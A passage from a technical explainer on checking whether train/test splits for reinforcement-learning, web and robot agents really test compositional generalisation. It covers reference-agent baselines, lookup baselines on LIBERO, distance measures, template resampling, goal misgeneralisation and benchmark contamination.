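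C and compound divergence both compare how common something is in the test and in training. Compound divergence sums over all combinations, while C depends only on the one that training covers worst. A split can therefore have a low compound divergence and still contain a rare situation that makes most attempts fail.

How much practice on combined problems a model needs is less clear. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, these models could solve many chains without training on any.

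*Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems by imitation, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains when the imitation stage had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when it had included none, even though the models had all the separate skills.

This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose first stage also contained no combinations. The tasks used at the start of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, some of which their model could already solve. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, and a model that has never chained two problems may never succeed at three. Repeating *Select and Improve* with pairs as the first reinforcement-learning tasks would test this explanation.

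### Holding out a whole family of combinations

A test with longer chains changes both the combination and the length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two changes in Countdown. They describe each solution by its pattern, writing 9/3 + 1 as A/B + C. They removed this pattern from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built from it, and trained small Qwen2.5 models on the remaining puzzles with three and four numbers. The test patterns were new but no longer than those in training.

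The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the three-number one. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write expressions with these patterns, but it very rarely did so for puzzles that they would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning mainly taught it to tell where a pattern fits.

Park and colleagues also found that some combinations are much harder than others made from equally familiar parts. A model trained on all patterns was right 88% of the time when its four-number solution divided one two-number expression by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. In the second case, the model has to choose division before writing the complicated part. Compound divergence doesn't account for such differences, so two splits with the same divergence can differ a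 lot in difficulty.

### The agent's exploration changes the split

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own attempts, so the list of training tasks doesn't determine which combinations it encounters or which states it visits.

In Countdown, suppose a designer holds out the pattern A/B + C but keeps a training puzzle that asks for 4 from the numbers 6, 2 and 1. The intended solution is 6 − 2 × 1, but 6/2 + 1 also works, and a reward based only on the result is the same for both solutions. The agent can therefore find the held-out pattern during training and be rewarded for it, unless the designer removes every training puzzle that the pattern could solve.

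On the shop site, an agent in split A should only sort orders and filter customers, but while exploring it might sort the customers page or filter the orders page. If each mistake makes up 1% of its attempts and the rest divide evenly between the two intended pairings, compound divergence is 0.32 when measured on the attempts and 1 when measured on the task list. The agent gets no reward for the mistakes, so it probably learns less from them than the lower divergence suggests, but it may still learn where the sort control on the customers page is.

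The task list can also make the test look more familiar than it is. If the agent fails a training task every time, it may never perform the combination that the task was meant to teach.

Two agents with the same training tasks can therefore face different compound divergences, and a designer can't calculate either before training. A practical compromise is to build the split from the task list, save the agent's attempts during training, and recalculate the divergence from them. For a language model, this still leaves out pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids that gap by pretraining a model only on known chains of symbol changes, where researchers can check every step. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

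In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained language models on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. They compared attempts directly, matching each test attempt with the most similar training attempts, judged by shared words and symbols. They did this for several harnesses, the programs that manage what a model reads and does.

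With one harness, the model writes code that divides a long text into pieces and passes each piece to a separate model call. The model's test attempts closely resembled successful training attempts and earned similar rewards. With another harness, Pi, rewards fell sharply on some longer tasks even when the attempts resembled those from training. The model had learned habits such as reading a fixed part of the data, which worked for short texts but missed most of a long one.

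## Checking whether a split tests generalisation

Compound divergence measures how much the combinations differ between the training and test sets, but it can't guarantee that a good test score shows generalisation. The test tasks might be easier than the training tasks, or the agent might solve them by replaying what it did in training. A designer can check for problems like these, and it is sensible to start with difficulty because it affects how to interpret every later score.

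### Comparing gains with a reference agent

To check difficulty, the designer runs a reference agent, which hasn't trained on the training side, on both sides of the split. The trained agent's gain over the reference on each side is then more informative than its raw scores:

adjusted gap = (T_seen − R_seen) − (T_unseen − R_unseen)

If a reference agent does equally well on the training and test sets, the difference between the trained agent's scores on them is the ordinary generalisation gap. If the reference agent's two scores are far apart, the difference partly reflects how hard each set is, and the designer should rebalance the split or report the trained agent's gains over the reference agent instead of its scores.

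The answer depends on the choice of reference. The scores that Vattikonda and colleagues report for their Llama agent on WorkArena give four different gaps, in percentage points:

| Reference agent | Gain on the 24 training tasks | Gain on the 7 held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 35.4 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| The same model before training | 27.1 | 24.6 | 2.5 |
| Its teacher, Llama-3.3-70B | −0.6 | −15.2 | 14.6 |
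| GPT-4o | −6.7 | −26.9 | 20.2 |

The untrained model solved less than 10% of the tasks on either side, so although it seems the natural choice, it can't show much about which side is harder. The two stronger models give much larger gaps, but those gaps differ by almost six points. It is best to use at least two reference agents that each solve a fair share of the tasks on both sides, as GPT-5.5 did for Gan and colleagues.

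Navarro and colleagues used a different kind of reference for their road-traffic splits. They trained it on the same scenes as the other prediction programs but gave it only the car's own past path, with no map or other road users. On the split that holds out unusual road layouts, its error in the car's final position was 4.6% lower on the test side, probably because many of the held-out roads are straight and simple. The errors of the four more capable programs rose by 8% to 37%. Wayformer's error, the lowest of the four on the test side, rose by 8% in raw terms but 13% relative to the reference, because the easier roads had hidden part of the effect of the new layouts.

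On the split by number of irrelevant road users, error rose by 21% on average, which might have come from removing those road users from the test scenes. The same reference has no information about other road users, so removing them can't affect it, but its error still rose by 12%. Roughly half of the average rise therefore seems to come from scenes where the car's own path is harder to predict.

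### Training a second agent on the test tasks

A low test score may also mean that the tasks are impossible, or too hard for this kind of agent to learn. To check, the designer trains a second agent on the test side of the split. On the shop's admin site, the second agent could practise on 292 of the 365 "filter customers" instances, and both agents could then attempt the other 73. If only the second agent succeeds, the first one failed because it hadn't practised this kind of task. If both fail, the low score is little evidence about generalisation.

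The ALFWorld results from Ferraz and colleagues include a comparison of this kind. Qwen 2.5-7B solved most of the hard chores when its training included every type of chore, so the hard chores were learnable.

An agent trained in the test environment doesn't always achieve the best possible score there, as Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They built 60 versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, many with random noise added to the rules so that the game could occasionally jump to a position that normal play doesn't allow. They trained one agent in the original game and another in the noisy version, then tested both in the noisy version. In several cases the agent trained in the original game scored higher. The same happened with some more natural changes, such as letting the ghosts in PacMan teleport.

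Bono and colleagues suggest that some environments are easier to learn from, much as a tennis player may learn the basic strokes faster indoors than in the wind. They also compared which actions the two agents had tried in each state. The agent trained on the test version tended to perform better when the two had explored different state-action pairs, and equally well or worse when they had explored mostly the same pairs. Most of these agents stored a separate value for each pair in a table, so the effect may differ in agents with large neural networks.

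Success by the second agent therefore proves that the tasks can be learned, but the agent may also fail on learnable tasks. Before concluding that the tasks can't be learned, the designer could train the second agent on the training side first and then on the test side, or ask a person to try the tasks.

Some impossible tasks can be found without any training. Gan and colleagues gave their web agents 25 steps per task, but the demonstrations for 11 of the 174 test tasks were longer than that, so an agent that followed the demonstrated routes could complete only about 94% of the tasks. Generated tasks need particular care. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained a network to generate new grid mazes, and a little over 70% of them had a path from the start to the goal. They used these mazes for training and kept only those that an agent had solved at least once. For a test set,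 searching each maze for a path would be better, because keeping only solved mazes would also remove hard but possible ones.

### Solving the test by lookup

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues exposed weak text-to-SQL splits with a lookup baseline that fills the slots of stored queries. An equivalent baseline for an agent finds the most similar situation in the training records and repeats what worked there. If this baseline does nearly as well as the trained agent, a good score on the split is not evidence of anything beyond recall.

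The clearest recent case comes from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the lookup check works the same way for any agent with records of successful attempts.

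Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. LIBERO therefore uses an instance split in which only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice by eye.

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, measured how well lookup performs on it without training a policy. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, each with the short series of movements that followed. At test time, their program finds the stored moments most similar to the current one, using at most one per demonstration, and carries out a weighted average of their movements. A moment at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ is a constant, so closer matches count for more. The distance combines camera images, the arm's position,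 the instruction and the time since the start.

They ran it on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which makes the same tasks harder in seven ways, such as by changing the camera angle, lighting or wording. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of four of the nine trained models they tested.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 74.0 |
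| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 |
| Lookup | 91.7 | 82.4 |

Lookup came within six points of the best model on LIBERO and beat seven of the nine models on LIBERO-Plus. The second result is more surprising because LIBERO-Plus does create a distribution shift. However, a new camera angle or a rephrased instruction hardly changes the movements the arm has to make, so a stored solution still works once the program has found it. A designer who replaces a weak test with a harder one should therefore run the lookup check again.

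When one lookup method fails on a split, a different one may still succeed. When Grachev and colleagues compared raw pixels instead of the features computed by an image-recognition network, success on LIBERO fell from 91.7% to 57.2%. A designer who tried only the pixel version might have concluded that LIBERO requires much more than recall. Using only the single nearest demonstration at each point gave 78.6%. The amount of stored experience also matters, since success was 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations.

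A successful lookup also does not prove that the trained models work by recall. Grachev and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the models' movements with those lookup would have chosen in the same situations. For five of the eight models they could compare, lookup's predictions were closer to the model's movements than to the movements in held-out demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues found signs of recall in the models' behaviour. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

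Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use the internal activity of an agent's network to identify which of 200 Procgen training levels the agent was playing. Averaged over 16 games, the classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The generalisation gap tended to be larger when the activity revealed more about the level, with a correlation of 0.6. This check needs no test levels, so a designer can run it early, but it can't replace the test. When Garcin and colleagues trained agents mainly on levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, the gap shrank because training scores fell, and test scores didn't improve.

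### Plotting performance against distance

If a split tests a distribution shift, a larger shift should usually lead to a larger drop in performance. A designer can build several test sets at different measured distances from the training tasks and plot the agent's scores against distance. If there is no trend, either the distance measure leaves out differences that affect the agent, or something else, such as difficulty, determines the score.

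The simplest version changes a single factor, as when *LIBERO-PRO* moves an object progressively further from its usual place. The models OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. A single test at 0.5 units would have given all three models the same score.

When several factors change at once, the designer needs a way to combine them. Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues (2022) built a simulator for this purpose, described in *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*. In one of its games, the agent pushes a ball to a goal past magnets and patches of sand. The researcher chooses the distribution of every property, such as the ball's mass and position, so the distance between two sets of tasks is easy to calculate.

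SEGAR uses the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two sets of the same size, it pairs each training task with a different test task so that the average squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, then takes the square root of that average. Suppose the balls weigh 1 and 2 in the training tasks, and 2 and 3 in the test tasks. Pairing 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 gives an average squared difference of 1. The other pairing gives (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, which is larger, so the distance is √1 = 1.

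Hjelm and colleagues trained agents on many sets of tasks and found that the generalisation gap grew with this distance (p ≈ 0.000015). The trend was much less clear within individual types of task. It was weak at best for arenas with extra objects or patches of ground, and absent for the easiest tasks.

Even the clearer trends have another possible explanation. In the breakdown by type of task, the training and test tasks came from the same distribution, and the experiments differed in their number of training levels. A small sample tends to lie further from any other sample, and the CoinRun results showed that agents with few training levels have larger gaps. The measured distance may therefore partly reflect the number of levels. In another experiment, the test tasks came from a harder distribution, which increased both distance and difficulty. To isolate the effect of distance, a designer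 would have to keep the number of levels and the reference agent's score constant.

The measure also covers only how tasks begin, so two tasks with the same starting positions but different rewards have a distance of zero. Because the measure adds up differences in mass, position and other properties, changing the units of one property can change which test set is furthest away.

### Checking what the agent practised on

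A distance between the official training set and the test set can be misleading if the agent spends most of its time on other tasks. Some training methods choose which levels to practise more often, and some invent new ones. Garcin and colleagues introduced the ShiftGap to measure the effect:

ShiftGap(π) = Σ P(i) V(i) − (1/|L|) Σ V(i)

The first sum runs over all levels the agent practises on, where P(i) is how often it practises level i and V(i) is its expected return there. The second sum runs over L, the original training levels, weighted equally. A large positive value means the agent does well on what it practised but poorly on the levels the designer meant it to learn.

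The experiment used grid mazes where green moss tends to lie near the goal and orange lava further away. The agent sees only a few squares at a time, so it has to learn to follow the moss. There were 512 original training mazes and 2,048 test mazes from the same generator. The best possible return is close to 1.

| Training method | Return, original training mazes | Return, test mazes | Generalisation gap | ShiftGap |
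|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal practice on the 512 mazes | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| VAE-DRED, adds mazes from a network trained to imitate the 512 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ACCEL, makes new mazes by repeated small edits | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.66 |

ACCEL has the smallest generalisation gap of the three because its agents did equally badly on both sides of the official split. They had learned to solve a different kind of maze, one without the link between moss and goal. Their high ShiftGap distinguishes them from agents that had learned nothing.

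Garcin and colleagues also measured the shift directly, by comparing how often each kind of tile appears at each distance from the goal. Among the seven methods that changed how often agents practised each maze or added new mazes, the ranking from smallest to largest shift nearly matched the ranking from best to worst test score. Practising the 512 mazes equally created no shift but came only fourth on the test, probably because the agents had memorised too much. Keeping practice close to the intended distribution therefore helps, but it doesn't prevent overfitting.

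For a template split, a designer can make the same comparison by recording how many training episodes come from each template. An agent whose training method favours easy tasks may have trained mostly on a few templates.

### Counting templates and redrawing the split

A test with hundreds of instances can still be a very small sample if they come from only a few templates. Gan and colleagues' trained agent solved one of 15 tasks on unseen templates, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 0.2% to 32%. This interval assumes that the 15 tasks are independent. If several share a template, an agent that solves one will probably solve the others, and the interval should be wider.

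A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent tasks:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of instances, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between results on the same template. Suppose a test has 200 instances, ten from each of 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.5. It is then about as precise as a test with 36 independent tasks. For an agent that solves half the instances, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points, while the usual formula for independent instances would give 3.5. At a correlation of 1, the test would be only as precise as one with 20 independent tasks.

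A designer can avoid estimating ρ by resampling templates. The designer draws 20 templates at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score on all their instances. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Gan and colleagues resampled individual tasks and found that reinforcement learning had raised their agent's overall success rate by 6.3 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.5. Since many of their tasks share templates, resampling templates would probably have widened this interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

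Resampling draws only from the templates already in the test. To measure how much the result depends on which templates were held out, the designer has to redraw the split and retrain from scratch. Training again on the same split with new random seeds doesn't measure this, because the test templates stay the same.

Scores can vary a lot between splits. The score of Fu and Liu's Llama model varied by 16 points across three CFQ splits with almost the same compound divergence, while reinforcement learning raised its average by less than three points. A small improvement can still be real if both methods are tested on the same splits, because the differences between splits then largely cancel out. But if one method does better on some splits and worse on others, a result from a single split can't show which is better.

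### Breaking habits that always earn a reward

A split could pass every check so far even if the agent relies on a shortcut that works on both sides of the split, such as running right in CoinRun instead of looking for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested for this shortcut by training agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then moving it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they often ran past the coin. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

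The agents could not have learned from the original training levels which behaviour the designers wanted, so the result is less a sign of poor learning than of a gap in the usual test. A designer can close this gap by listing the features that go with reward in every training task, such as the position of the coin or the filter button, and changing them one at a time in the test. It also helps to record what the agent does, because it scores zero whether it runs past the coin or falls into a pit.

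An obvious test for agents that follow instructions is to remove the instruction. Grachev and colleagues did this with their lookup program on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Group of tasks | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 88.0 | 77.6 |
| Object | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Goal | 97.6 | 8.8 |
| Long | 81.4 | 72.4 |

In the Object group, the program could work out the task from the scene alone, so a high score there is no evidence that a model reads its instructions. The Goal group has ten tasks, and without the instruction the program did about as well as if it had picked one at random. The Goal score is therefore the one to use for judging whether a robot follows instructions, and averaging over all four groups hides the difference.

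This also affects one of the best-known findings in *LIBERO-PRO*. When *LIBERO-PRO* substituted meaningless letters for the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket, the model made nearly the same movements as before. But that task comes from the Object group, where a model never needs the instruction. So the finding shows that the model can do that task without language. A test on the Goal group would show much more about whether it ignores language in general.

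Failures can have more than one explanation too. In another trial, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it couldn't combine the two skills. But it may have failed because the combined task is longer, or because the second part begins with a bowl on the stove, which may not have been true in any demonstration of turning the stove on. Starting with the bowl on the stove and asking the model only to turn the stove on would help separate these explanations.

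### Testing for exposure before reinforcement learning

A language model's pretraining data may have included the test tasks. If so, holding them out of reinforcement learning does little to test generalisation. Ferraz and colleagues suspected that this had happened with one Qwen model because it did unusually well on ALFWorld before they trained it. A high starting score is only weak evidence, because the model may be better at such tasks for other reasons.

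A more direct check is to give the model the beginning of a test task and ask it to write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* after other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even with random rewards. Given the first 60% of problems from the benchmark MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of them word for word. It completed none from a benchmark released after the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, but random rewards did not. Some of the gains on MATH-500 therefore probably came from eliciting memorised answers, not from learning to reason.

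A gain from random rewards isn't always a sign of contamination, since the training may also make an agent repeat itself less, as it did for Che and colleagues' web agent. Still, a designer should test a new training method on some freshly generated tasks. If most of the improvement disappears on those tasks, and a reference agent scores at least as well on them as on the original test, the original test was probably contaminated.

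Fresh instances only prevent a model from relying on its memory of the exact task. A model that has read the manual for the shop's software may still know how to filter customers, even if the date in the task is new. A designer can test for this by asking the model to describe the steps without access to the site. If it names the right menus, the page isn't new to it, regardless of how the tasks were split. Failing to name them is weaker evidence that the page is new, because a model may recognise a menu that it couldn't describe from memory.

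A model may also have trained on the test data in an earlier stage of the same project. Grachev and colleagues held out some demonstrations to measure how well different networks recognise similar situations. They had to leave the fine-tuned robot models out of part of this analysis because those models had already trained on the held-out demonstrations. Keeping a list of everything each saved model has trained on makes such overlaps easier to catch.

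### Choosing the final version without the test

The last check is how much researchers would inflate the score by using the test templates to choose between saved versions of an agent. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 10%, and the test has 15 tasks. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 23% on average. Versions from one training run resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller. It increases with the number of versions and decreases with the number of test tasks.

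Grachev and colleagues show how to measure how much tuning on test positions inflates a score. LIBERO has no validation set, so they tuned their lookup program on ten of the 50 official starting positions for each task. Its success rate was 91.6% on the other 40 positions and 91.7% on all 50, so the tuning had barely inflated the score. That is reassuring for a lookup program with only a few settings and a test with 2,000 episodes, but it would be less so for a large agent and a handful of templates. The unused positions also belong to the same 40 tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the settings would suit new tasks.

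Choosing between programs on new instances of the training tasks keeps the test tasks out of the choice, but it can pick the wrong program. This happens in the road-layout split of Navarro and colleagues. On familiar layouts, AutoBot had the smallest error in the car's final position, 2.53 metres, compared with 2.72 for Wayformer. On the held-out layouts, AutoBot's error was 3.46 metres and Wayformer's was 2.93. A team that chose between them on familiar layouts would have picked AutoBot, whose error on the held-out layouts was 18% larger than Wayformer's.

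A separate group of validation templates, like the one in *TrustSQL*, avoids both problems if there are enough templates. If there aren't, researchers can fix the rule for choosing a version in advance, such as always using the last saved one, and run the test once. They can still publish the other versions' scores if they state which version they had chosen before the test.
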